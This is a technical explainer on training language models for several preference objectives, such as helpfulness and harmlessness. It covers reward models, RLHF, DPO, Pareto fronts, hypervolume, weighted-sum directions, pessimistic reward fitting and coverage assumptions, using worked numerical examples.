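# Training a language model on several preference objectives with a weighted sum of rewards

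## What is the model trained on, and what counts as doing well on several objectives?

Multi-objective preference training adjusts a language model so that its answers do well by several standards at once. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a single score for how good an answer is. In the multi-objective version, each standard has its own set of comparisons and its own score fitted to them. Developers then combine the scores in a weighted sum, because training needs a single number.

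### Separate labels for separate objectives

People find it easier to compare answers on one objective at a time than to judge which is better overall. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give two everyday examples: it is easier to compare essays on novelty, clarity or correctness than overall, and easier to rank cities by food, nightlife or safety than to pick one for a holiday. For language models, the usual objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, and an overall judgement is especially problematic because the two can conflict. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, the paper behind a widely used safety dataset, give the example of a user asking how to synthesise methamphetamine. An accurate step-by-step recipe is helpful but extremely harmful. A labeller who must choose between the recipe and a refusal has to decide how much help outweighs how much harm,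 and another labeller may decide differently.

The BeaverTails dataset labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Ji and colleagues collected questions that people had written to provoke bad behaviour ("red-team" prompts) and generated several answers to each with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it fell into none of them. They then ranked the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, placing every safe answer above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking. The larger release covers 16,851 prompts and has 361,903 comparisons, each labelled for both objectives. Researchers can therefore split it into two preference datasets with the same questions and answers, as *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did with a 10,000-example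 subset.

Even when crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, they agreed with one another on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, against 82% for the safe-or-unsafe label. Some evidence suggests that separating the two still helps. Ji and colleagues also had their annotators rank answers by a blend of both qualities, and trained a model on those rankings. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred that model to the original Alpaca-7B about 65% of the time on helpfulness and 69% on harmlessness. For a model trained on the separate labels, the figures were 86% and 83%. However, the two runs also used different training algorithms, and the second adjusted the weight on harm during training, so the separate labels can't explain the whole gap.

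BeaverTails compares the same answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while other datasets use different prompts for each. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data now known as HH-RLHF through two tasks. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with writing, questions or plans and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to get the model to produce something bad, such as help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Separate tasks make sense because an ordinary request, such as for help with a letter, seldom yields anything harmful to compare. They also made the amounts of data uneven. The first round had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, while later rounds added 74,000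 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness.

A scoring model trained mainly on one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other. That implies a systematic error, probably because compliant answers tend to be preferred for requests for help but not for red-team prompts. This matters for a weighted sum because every objective's model must score every answer, including answers to prompts unlike any it was trained on.

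Bai and colleagues instead pooled both sets and trained one scoring model on the mixture. They found that it favoured helpful answers where help was appropriate and polite refusals where it was not. A single score can therefore serve two objectives, but a developer who wants a different balance has to change the mixture and retrain the scoring model. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are both still in use, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) tests its method on them.

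### From comparisons to a reward

From here on, x is a prompt and y is a response. The **policy** π(y|x) is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The **reference policy** π_ref is the model before preference training. A **preference pair** is two responses to the same prompt with a label for which is better on one objective; y_w is the winner and y_l is the loser. The pairs for objective i form the dataset D_i. A **reward model** r_i(x,y) is a function fitted to D_i that scores a response on objective i. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

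The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Its assumption is that every response has some underlying reward, and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. To fit a reward model, developers choose the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood

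L_i = − Σ log σ(r_i(x,y_w) − r_i(x,y_l)), summed over the pairs in D_i

A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 1 adds 0.31 to this loss, and a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds 1.31. Ji and colleagues used losses of this kind to train models that picked the labelled winner in 78% of held-out helpfulness comparisons and 74% of harmlessness comparisons.

The formula can fit labels from people who disagree, but it treats their disagreement as noise around a reward they all share. Two groups with strong, opposite preferences therefore produce the same fitted reward as a crowd that is nearly indifferent. The size of the margin between two responses is also inferred, because the labels record only which one was preferred. Bai and colleagues recorded how strongly workers preferred a response, but they used this only to discard the weakest preferences and then counted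 the rest equally.

Nor can comparisons fix where zero lies. Take any function f of the prompt alone and replace r(x,y) with r(x,y) + f(x). The difference between two responses to the same prompt becomes

[r(x,y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + f(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

so every predicted probability, and with it the loss, stays as it was. A reward of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is the better one. Developers pin the level down by convention, for instance by shifting rewards to average zero; Xiong and Singh require a constant average reward under some known baseline policy. Multiplying a reward by a constant is another matter. It does change the predicted probabilities, and the scale of each fitted reward becomes important once rewards are added together.

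### What the training maximises

With a reward in hand, the obvious next step would be to look for the policy with the highest average reward. Practitioners add a brake:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x comes from a set of prompts and y from the policy π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when π and π_ref are identical and grows as they move apart, and β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

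This problem has an exact solution, and most of the mathematics of combining objectives rests on it. Fix a prompt and move the reward inside the logarithm:

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β·E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)))]

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

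π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective equals −β·KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x), where π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) and Z(x) is the normalizing constant. The second term does not depend on the policy π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π_r.

The optimum is thus the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training. Suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref and one has a reward higher by 1. At β = 1, the trained policy favours the better response by 2.7 to 1, the same odds at which labellers prefer it under Bradley–Terry. The odds rise to 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Adding f(x) to the reward again has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator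 and Z(x) by the same factor.

Nobody can evaluate this formula directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 responses of just ten tokens. RLHF instead samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy step by step, usually with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm.

### Direct Preference Optimization

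Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid both Z(x) and the sampling. They take the logarithm of the optimum and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry probabilities are blind to any such term. If we substitute this expression into the reward-model loss, Z(x) cancels between winner and loser. Writing π_θ for the policy in training leaves the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), averaged over the preference pairs:

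L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

This is the reward-model loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward. Training becomes a classification problem on a fixed dataset, with no separate reward model and no responses to sample. Each step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, most strongly for pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality. If π_ref gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in this form for some policy, up to the shift f(x), which has no effect.

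The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's output above human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still uses the same derivation to present the method.

### Comparing policies on two objectives

Everything so far concerns one reward. With several, each policy has a list of scores, its average reward on each objective, and two lists need not have an order. Take four policies with invented scores, higher being better on both counts:

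| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

One policy **dominates** another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D, so there is no reason to keep D, whatever the developer's priorities. Among A, B and C, any policy that scores higher than another on one objective scores lower on the other objective. A policy is **Pareto optimal** if no available policy dominates it, and the scores of all such policies make up the **Pareto front**. Here the front consists of the scores of A, B and C.

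The true front is defined over every possible policy and by people's actual preferences. Researchers train only a handful of models and plot their scores, often measured by fitted reward models. Zhou and colleagues call the result an empirical front. A plot of two rewards also may not show how far each policy has moved from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues warn that a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL divergence is not necessarily an improvement, and the same applies to a point slightly further out on a front.

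To compare whole sets of policies, papers often report the **hypervolume**, which is measured from a reference point worse than all the scores. It is the size of the region containing every score combination above that point that at least one policy in the set matches or beats on every objective. With two objectives, it is the area of a union of rectangles. In the example, with (0, 0) as the reference point, A gives a strip of width 1 and height 5, B gives a strip of width 2 and height 4, and C gives a strip of width 2 and height 1. The total is 5 + 8 + 2 = 15, and D adds nothing. A new policy at (4, 3) would raise the total to 17.

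Hypervolume is attractive because it reflects, in one number, both how close the solutions come to the front and how well they cover it (*UniARM*, 2026). It also never contradicts dominance, since a set that dominates another has a strictly larger hypervolume (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, *The Hypervolume Indicator*, 2020).

When neither set dominates the other, the choice of reference point can change which one has the larger hypervolume. Suppose a rival method produces a single model at (4, 4). Measured from (0, 0), its hypervolume is 16, compared with 15 for A, B and C together. Measured from (−1, −1), its hypervolume is 25, compared with 26 for the three models. *APEX* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, mentions this sensitivity and uses different reference points for different comparisons. The problem also affects language models, because fitted rewards have no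 natural zero and so no reference point is obviously correct. A small difference in hypervolume between two methods deserves little trust unless it holds when the reference point changes.

A large hypervolume also doesn't help a developer choose which one model to release. With a single reward, A, B and C could be ranked, and training would aim for the best. With two, Guerreiro and colleagues observe, the best solution depends on the decision-maker's subjective preferences. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives "with no natural scalarization", meaning there is no given rule for combining them into one number. Separate preference datasets don't provide that rule either, because each label ranks two answers on only one of the objectives and doesn't show how much helpfulness to give up for more harmlessness. Someone has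 to decide this trade-off, and so which point of the front to aim for. In the methods considered here, they specify it with a list of weights called the direction vector.

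## What does it mean to project rewards onto a direction?

The direction vector d = (d_1, …, d_m) has one weight for each of the m objectives. To get the single number that training needs, developers multiply each reward by its weight and add the results:

r_d(x,y) = Σ_i d_i r_i(x,y)

This sum is the inner product of d with the reward vector, the list of a response's rewards. Replacing several objectives with such a sum is called linear scalarisation. Xiong and Singh describe it as projecting the reward vector onto a direction. The geometric description shows which responses get equal scores, and how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another.

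Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car. Response A gives full instructions, response B explains what a locksmith would do and how to find one, and response C refuses. (These are single responses, unlike the policies A to D in the earlier table.) The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. With invented rewards, the direction d = (0.7, 0.3) and a KL penalty of strength β = 0.5, the results are:

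| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score r_d | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.11 |

### Responses as points

Plot each response as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, and draw d as an arrow from the origin. The score is then

d·r = ‖d‖ × (‖r‖ cos θ)

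where ‖d‖ = √(Σ d_i²) is the length of the arrow, ‖r‖ is the length of the reward vector and θ is the angle between the two. The part in brackets is the signed length of the projection. To find it, drop a perpendicular from the response's point to the line that runs along d, and measure from the origin to where it lands. The length is negative if it lands behind the origin. Here the arrow has length 0.76 and A's projection has length 1.84, and multiplying them gives A's score of 1.4.

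Two responses tie when d·(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) = 0, so the line joining their points is perpendicular to d. Every response that ties with B lies on one line through B, which includes the more helpful (1.5, 0.5) and the more harmless (0.9, 1.9). With three objectives, the ties form a plane. Boyd and Lall draw the same picture in *Multi-objective least-squares*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, for two quantities to be minimized. The relative weight sets the slope of the lines, and the best solution is on the line with the smallest weighted sum that still touches the region of possible outcomes.

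The slope of these lines shows how much harmlessness makup for lost helpfulness: a response that loses one unit of helpfulness has to gain d_1/d_2 = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 units of harmlessness to keep the same score. A scores higher than B because moving from A to B loses 0.8 units of helpfulness and gains 1.2 units of harmlessness, which is only 1.5 units gained for each unit lost. The required rate is the same everywhere on the plot, so a weighted sum can't make harmlessness count for more when a response is dangerous and for less when it is already safe, unless the reward model's scores already reflect this difference.

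Adding the same amount to an objective's rewards for every response to a prompt still has no effect on training, because it moves the points on the plot without changing the gaps between their scores. But doubling every harmlessness reward has the same effect as doubling d_2, so the rate of 2.33 is specific to the units of the two reward models.

### From scores to a policy

Projection leaves a single reward, r_d, so the exact solution for a single reward applies. The three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, so their probabilities after training are proportional to exp(r_d/β), which is exp(2.8) = 16.4 for A, exp(2.4) = 11.0 for B and exp(1.2) = 3.3 for C. Dividing each value by their total gives the probabilities in the table. The trained policy's average helpfulness is 0.53 × 2 + 0.36 × 1.2 ≈ 1.50, and its average harmlessness is 0.36 × 1.2 + 0.11 × 2 ≈ 0.65. The reference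 policy averages 1.07 on both.

These averages make the policy a point on the same plot, and it projects onto d in the same way, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

E[r_d] = d·E[r]

Any policy that chooses among these three responses has average rewards in the triangle with corners A, B and C. Without a KL penalty, the best policy would always give response A, the corner furthest along d. The penalty keeps the optimum inside the triangle. Always answering with A gives an average score of 1.4, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The resulting penalty of 0.55 reduces the score to 0.85, which is below the reference policy's 1.07. The optimal policy has an average score of 1.24 and a penalty of 0.08, for a net score of 1.16.

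Xiong and Singh also express the goal as a distance. They subtract the penalty β·KL from a policy's average on each objective, which gives a slightly lower point. They then pick a target c at least as high as the weighted reward of any policy, and draw the line on which the weighted sum equals c. If the weights add up to one, the distance from the policy's point to that line is

(c − d·E[r] + β·KL) / ‖d‖

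Only the part in brackets depends on the policy, so the policy closest to the line also has the highest weighted reward after the penalty. With c = 1.4, the reference policy is 0.44 from the line and the optimal policy is 0.31 from it. For a weighted sum, using the distance is just another way to write the same problem. The distance becomes useful when the target has a curved edge, because the direction towards the target then changes as the policy moves.

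### When the length of the direction matters

Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the exchange rate alone, and every response keeps its rank. Whether the trained policy changes depends on how the developer writes the KL penalty. The usual objective has one penalty outside the sum. If we multiply d by a positive constant c, it becomes

E[c·d·r] − β·KL = c × (E[d·r] − (β/c)·KL)

The factor in front doesn't affect which policy is best, but the penalty inside has shrunk from β to β/c. With weights of 7 and 3 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the effective β in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the probability of response A rises from 53% to 98%. β acts as one more weight, because the objective is the inner product of (d_1, d_2, −β) with the list of average helpfulness, average harmlessness and KL divergence. Only the ratios among those three weights affect which policy is best, and lengthening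 d without changing β changes the ratios of d_1 and d_2 to β.

Xiong and Singh put the penalty inside the sum in Multi-Objective Projection (MOP), their procedure for learning at one fixed direction:

Σ_i d_i (E[r_i] − β·KL) = E[d·r] − β·(Σ_i d_i)·KL

The penalty now grows with the weights, so multiplying d by c multiplies the whole expression by c. The best policy therefore stays the same, and weights of 7 and 3 give exactly the probabilities in the table.

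The two objectives are identical when the weights add up to one. Xiong and Singh arrange this in the larger algorithm that calls MOP repeatedly. It computes each new direction as a vector of length one and then divides it by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which turns (0.92, 0.39) into (0.7, 0.3). If the weights are also non-negative, the score is an ordinary weighted average, so Response B, with 1.2 on both objectives, scores 1.2 whatever the weights.

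Other work leaves the direction at length one. Its entries then add up to 1 if all the weight is on one objective, but to √2 ≈ 1.41 if two objectives share it equally. Under the usual objective, equal weights of 0.71 therefore act like weights of 0.5 with a β that is 29% lower. In the example, replacing (0.7, 0.3) with its unit-length version changes the probabilities from 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11 to 0.58, 0.35 and 0.07, although the exchange rate is the same. A developer who compares unit-length directions at one value of β therefore varies both the balance between objectives and the strength of the penalty. For the same reason, published weights are hard to compare unless the papers also give the normalisation and the form of the penalty.

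### Negative weights

In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption, made so far, that more of each objective is better. They argue that a single reward tends to capture the preferences of an average user, and their method, Directional Preference Alignment, lets each user choose a direction, written as a vector of length one. Their two objectives are helpfulness and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A user who wants helpful but short answers can choose (0.8, −0.6), so that each point of helpfulness raises the score by 0.8 and each point of verbosity lowers it by 0.6.

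One of their illustrations uses summaries of *Romeo and Juliet*. A summary with 69 points for helpfulness and 62 for verbosity scores 0.8 × 69 − 0.6 × 62 = 18. A less wordy one, with 57 for helpfulness and 51 for verbosity, scores 15. The wordier summary scores higher despite the negative weight on verbosity because each point of helpfulness offsets 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 points of verbosity. Its 12 extra points of helpfulness would offset 16 extra points of verbosity, and it has only 11.

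Wang and colleagues never give verbosity a positive weight. Helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together, so a model that learns to be more helpful usually becomes wordier. They cite research in which answers grew to 2.5 times their original length over repeated rounds of DPO. They therefore draw their directions from the 45-degree range between (1, 0), which ignores verbosity, and (0.71, −0.71), where one extra point of verbosity cancels one extra point of helpfulness. Even with the second direction, the longer *Romeo and Juliet* summary would score higher, by 12 points to 11.

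A negative weight on an objective is the same as a positive weight on its opposite, so −0.6 times verbosity is 0.6 times brevity. A negative weight makes sense for verbosity, which many users want less of, but a negative weight on harmlessness would train the model to be harmful. Xiong and Singh's directions never have negative entries because of how they define a target. If a point meets the target, so does every point that is at least as good on all objectives, so the shortest path to the target region never requires a loss on any objective.

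Negative weights can also weaken or remove the penalty in MOP, which multiplies β by the sum of the weights. For (0.8, −0.6) that sum is 0.2, so the penalty shrinks by four fifths. For (0.71, −0.71) the sum is zero, so no penalty keeps the policy near the reference. Dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values does not help, because it turns (0.8, −0.6) into (0.57, −0.43), which adds up to only 0.14. A developer can avoid the problem by reversing the sign of the verbosity reward first and then using the weights 0.8 and 0.6. Wang and colleagues do not have this problem because they rank sampled responses by score with no KL term. The length of the direction does not affect their ranking.

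### Where the method comes from

Francis Edgeworth, an economist, described what is now called Pareto optimality in 1881, and Vilfredo Pareto developed the idea from 1896. Optimisation researchers later used weighted sums to find Pareto-optimal solutions, long before language models existed. If all the weights are positive, the available outcome with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. Any outcome that dominated it would be at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher, which is a contradiction. The argument can fail if a weight is zero. For example, a direction of (1, 0) puts all the weight on helpfulness, so two equally helpful responses get the same weighted sum even when one is more harmful.

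In 1968 Arthur Geoffrion proved that positive weights also limit how much of one objective can be gained per unit of another lost by moving away from the chosen solution. With two objectives, the limit is the exchange rate. For weights (0.7, 0.3), the unpenalised optimum is response A, and switching to another response can gain at most 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 units of harmlessness for each unit of helpfulness lost. Switching to B gains 1.5 units, and switching to C gains 1.

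With a KL penalty, the trained policy need not be on the Pareto front for the two rewards alone. Training with positive weights guarantees only that no policy with the same or lower KL divergence does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. In the example, the trained policy averages (1.50, 0.65). A policy that gives response A three times in eight and B the other five times averages (1.50, 0.75), which is just as helpful and more harmless, but its KL divergence is 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the trained policy.

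Boyd and Lall's engineering examples involve the same kind of compromise. In one, an engineer applies a series of forces to an object at rest to move it close to a target position without using much force. The weighted sum adds the squared error in the final position to a multiple of the sum of the squared forces. A similar sum, known as regularised least squares, balances how well an estimate fits sensor data against how large the estimate is. The KL penalty has a comparable role in preference training.

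In reinforcement learning, an agent may receive a separate reward for each objective at every step, and its total on each objective is the sum over the steps. A weighted sum of those totals equals the total of the weighted rewards at each step, because the order of addition makes no difference. A researcher can therefore apply the weights at every step and use an ordinary single-reward algorithm unchanged. Xiong and Singh adapted the idea of steering towards a target region from 2021 work by Yu and colleagues on reinforcement learning with several objectives and competing agents.

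## How is a model trained by reinforcement learning at one fixed direction?

The most direct way to train at a chosen direction is to run ordinary RLHF with the weighted sum r_d as the reward. Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF). It has five steps:

1. Fit one reward model to each preference dataset.
2. Take a batch of prompts and generate responses with the current policy, which at the start is the reference policy.
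3. Score each response with every reward model.
4. Combine the scores into r_d and subtract the KL penalty, which for a single response is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).
5. Update the policy to make responses with a high total more likely, and return to step 2.

Step 5 usually uses PPO, which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the total. PPO raises the probability of responses whose total is higher than predicted and lowers the probability of the rest. It also clips each update so that one batch cannot move the policy far from the version that generated the responses.

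Many recent studies instead use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each response's total reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Reward Hacking*).

Suppose the group for the locked-car prompt has one response of each kind. The scores of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.6 have a mean of 1.07 and a standard deviation of 0.34, so the normalized scores are 0.98 for the full instructions, 0.39 for the locksmith answer and −1.37 for the refusal. The KL penalty is still zero because the policy has not yet changed, so the first update makes the first two responses more likely and the refusal less likely. As the full instructions become more common, their penalty grows. When the probabilities reach 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, the score minus the penalty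 is 1.16 for all three responses. None is above the average, so the policy stops changing. These probabilities match those from the exact formula, but the procedure reaches them without computing Z(x).

### Why a new direction needs a new run

Step 1 takes one training run per objective on fixed data. The reward models do not depend on the weights, so developers can train them once for all weights or download them. Step 2 is slow because the policy generates text one token at a time. Step 3 runs every reward model on every response, along with the reference policy, which is needed to compute the penalty. Step 5 updates all the trainable parameters of the policy and, with PPO, of the value model. With three objectives, a PPO run can therefore involve six networks.

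The weights are used only in step 4, which takes a few multiplications, but changing them means repeating everything after step 1. The run produces one set of parameters, tuned to one r_d. Its stored samples help little with a different direction, because both algorithms need responses from the policy they are updating. Zhou and colleagues add that reinforcement learning is already unstable with one reward, and that conflicting objectives make it more unstable.

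The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives give 11 directions, three give 66 and four give 286. Lee and colleagues trained a single policy on many directions at once in 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time it took to train a separate policy for each direction.

### Fitting the rewards with doubt built in

MORLHF treats each fitted reward as exact. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a minimal example of how this can go wrong. One action has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but its estimate is much less certain. Training on the estimates still favours the first action.

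In other kinds of reinforcement learning, researchers handle this uncertainty with confidence intervals, using the lower end to be careful and the upper end to explore. These intervals are extremely hard to construct for large neural networks. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for them by adding a term to the reward model's loss, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents that term as the answer to reward uncertainty in RLHF. Xiong and Singh extend it to several rewards in the reward-based version of MOP.

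The extra term is the best value that any policy could reach if the rewards were correct. For weights that add up to one, it is

V_d(r) = max over π of { E[r_d(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) } = β·E[log Z(x)]

In the locked-car example it is 1.16. MOP fits all the reward models together, with L_i as the usual loss on dataset D_i:

offline: minimise η·Σ_i L_i(r_i) + V_d(r)

online: minimise η·Σ_i L_i(r_i) − V_d(r)

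Offline training uses fixed preference data. In online training, the policy for the fitted rewards answers a new prompt twice, someone compares the two answers, and the new pair is added to the data for the next round. Xiong and Singh write both problems as maximisations, with the signs reversed.

The offline version is pessimistic. It lowers the rewards of responses that the policy would favour, unless the lower rewards would fit the data much worse. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) frames the problem as finding the policy that does best under the least favourable rewards that remain plausible.

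The parameter η sets how much weight the data get relative to V_d. A very large η recovers the ordinary fit, and a small one lets V_d dominate. For the offline case, Xiong and Singh set η = 1/√M, where M is the number of pairs in each dataset. Since L_i is a sum over M pairs, the data term then grows roughly in proportion to √M, and the influence of pessimism fades as data accumulate. The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines how much each response affects V_d. V_d is close to the highest score of any response the reference policy can give when β is near zero, and close to the reference policy's average score when β is large.

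V_d also depends on the zero point of the rewards. Subtracting 100 from every reward leaves each L_i unchanged but lowers V_d by 100, so the offline problem has no solution without some restriction. Requiring the average reward under a baseline policy to be constant prevents such shifts.

### What pessimism changes

Suppose a user asks how to unblock a drain, and the reference policy is equally likely to recommend a chemical cleaner, a plunger or a plumber. The baseline policy always recommends the plumber, whose reward is fixed at zero on both objectives. People have compared the other two answers with the plumber answer, but only five of those comparisons cover the harmlessness of the cleaner. With d = (0.5, 0.5), β = 1 and η = 0.2, the two ways of fitting give:

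| Response | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Score, ordinary fit | Probability | Score, pessimistic fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 75 of 100 | 4 of 5 | 1.24 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Plunger | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| Plumber | – | – | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.17 |

The ordinary fit puts the cleaner first on the strength of four wins in five. Pessimism puts the plunger first. Setting the derivative of the offline objective to zero shows why. If n_i is the number of comparisons on objective i, then

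fitted win rate = observed win rate − d_i·π(y|x) / (η·n_i)

The correction for the cleaner's harmlessness is 0.5 × 0.36 / (0.2 × 5) = 0.18, which lowers the win rate from 80% to 62%. The correction for its helpfulness, which has 100 comparisons, is less than one percentage point. If the cleaner had won 80 of 100 harmlessness comparisons, it would have stayed ahead.

With the sign reversed, five comparisons are too few to stop the harmlessness reward for the cleaner from rising. Each increase raises V_d by more than it worsens the fit, so the reward climbs to whatever upper limit the developer allows. The policy then recommends the cleaner often, so people compare that answer more often and add data where there was little. This is useful for collecting data but would be a poor way to choose a model for release.

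The formula also shows that the correction depends on d_i, so the fitted rewards in MOP change with the direction, whereas MORLHF uses the same reward models for every direction. Fitting the rewards is also the computationally demanding part, because V_d involves a search for the best policy, which changes whenever the rewards do.

The choice of baseline policy also affects the trained policy. Cen and colleagues show that pessimism moves the trained policy towards the baseline and optimism moves it away, which is why the plumber answer's probability rose in the table. The same result allows a version of MOP without separate reward models.

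Cen and colleagues report that, with a single reward, the extra term improves a language model's results on summarisation and science questions. They used a version that trains the policy directly. In their language-model experiments, Xiong and Singh trained one policy per objective with PPO, using three downloaded reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and then combined the policies. They did not run reward-based MOP in these experiments.

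A simpler form of pessimism fits into step 3 of MORLHF. Developers train several reward models for the same objective. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes using either their lowest score or their mean score minus a multiple of the variance. Disagreement among the models then lowers the reward. This method requires more models, so using five for each of three objectives means training fifteen.

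### What the theory takes for granted

Xiong and Singh's guarantees for MOP, as part of their larger algorithm, depend on assumptions about the rewards and the data. Each true reward must be a weighted sum of features, r_i(x,y) = θ_i·φ_i(x,y), where φ_i is a known list of numbers describing the response and only the weights θ_i must be learned. Real reward models don't satisfy this assumption because they are neural networks that learn their own features. Xiong and Singh call the assumption "purely theoretical", and their practical algorithm doesn't require it.

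The offline guarantee also requires good coverage for every objective. Each pair in D_i gives a difference between the winner's features and the loser's. Coverage is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that averages the outer product of each difference with itself, and it measures how much the pairs vary along the combination of features where they vary least. For example, if no harmlessness pair differs in whether a response names a dose, those data cannot determine how much naming a dose matters. The bound depends on the objective with the worst coverage, so extra helpfulness pairs do not make up for poor coverage in the harmlessness data.

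Language models are unlikely to meet this condition. The final layer of Llama 2 7B, the model that Xiong and Singh fine-tuned, has 4,096 features. If a dataset has fewer than 4,096 pairs, the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero and the bound does not shrink as pairs are added. Larger datasets can also fail, because many combinations of features rarely vary in ordinary text. The proofs also assume that the search over policies finds the exact optimum, which PPO only approximates.

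### Scoring responses unlike the training data

Poor coverage arises in practice when the datasets contain different prompts, because each reward model must then score answers to a kind of prompt it was not trained on. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) notes that the two halves of HH-RLHF differ in this way.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured the effect in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They used a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to red-team prompts, and varied how often the prompt type matched the objective in training. When it always matched, as in the original data, all three of their reward-model designs were highly accurate on new matching examples, but accuracy fell to just below 55% on mismatched ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on mismatched examples rose for all three designs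 as the training prompts became more mixed. Labelling the same responses for every objective, as BeaverTails does, therefore has an advantage that more one-objective prompts may not offer.

Shared prompts do not remove the problem entirely. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created preferences from a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then tested reward models on examples where responses strong on one quality tended to be weak on the other. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in the training data and 59.7% when their correlation was 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset. The reward models were least reliable on these responses, whose ranking depends most on the weights.

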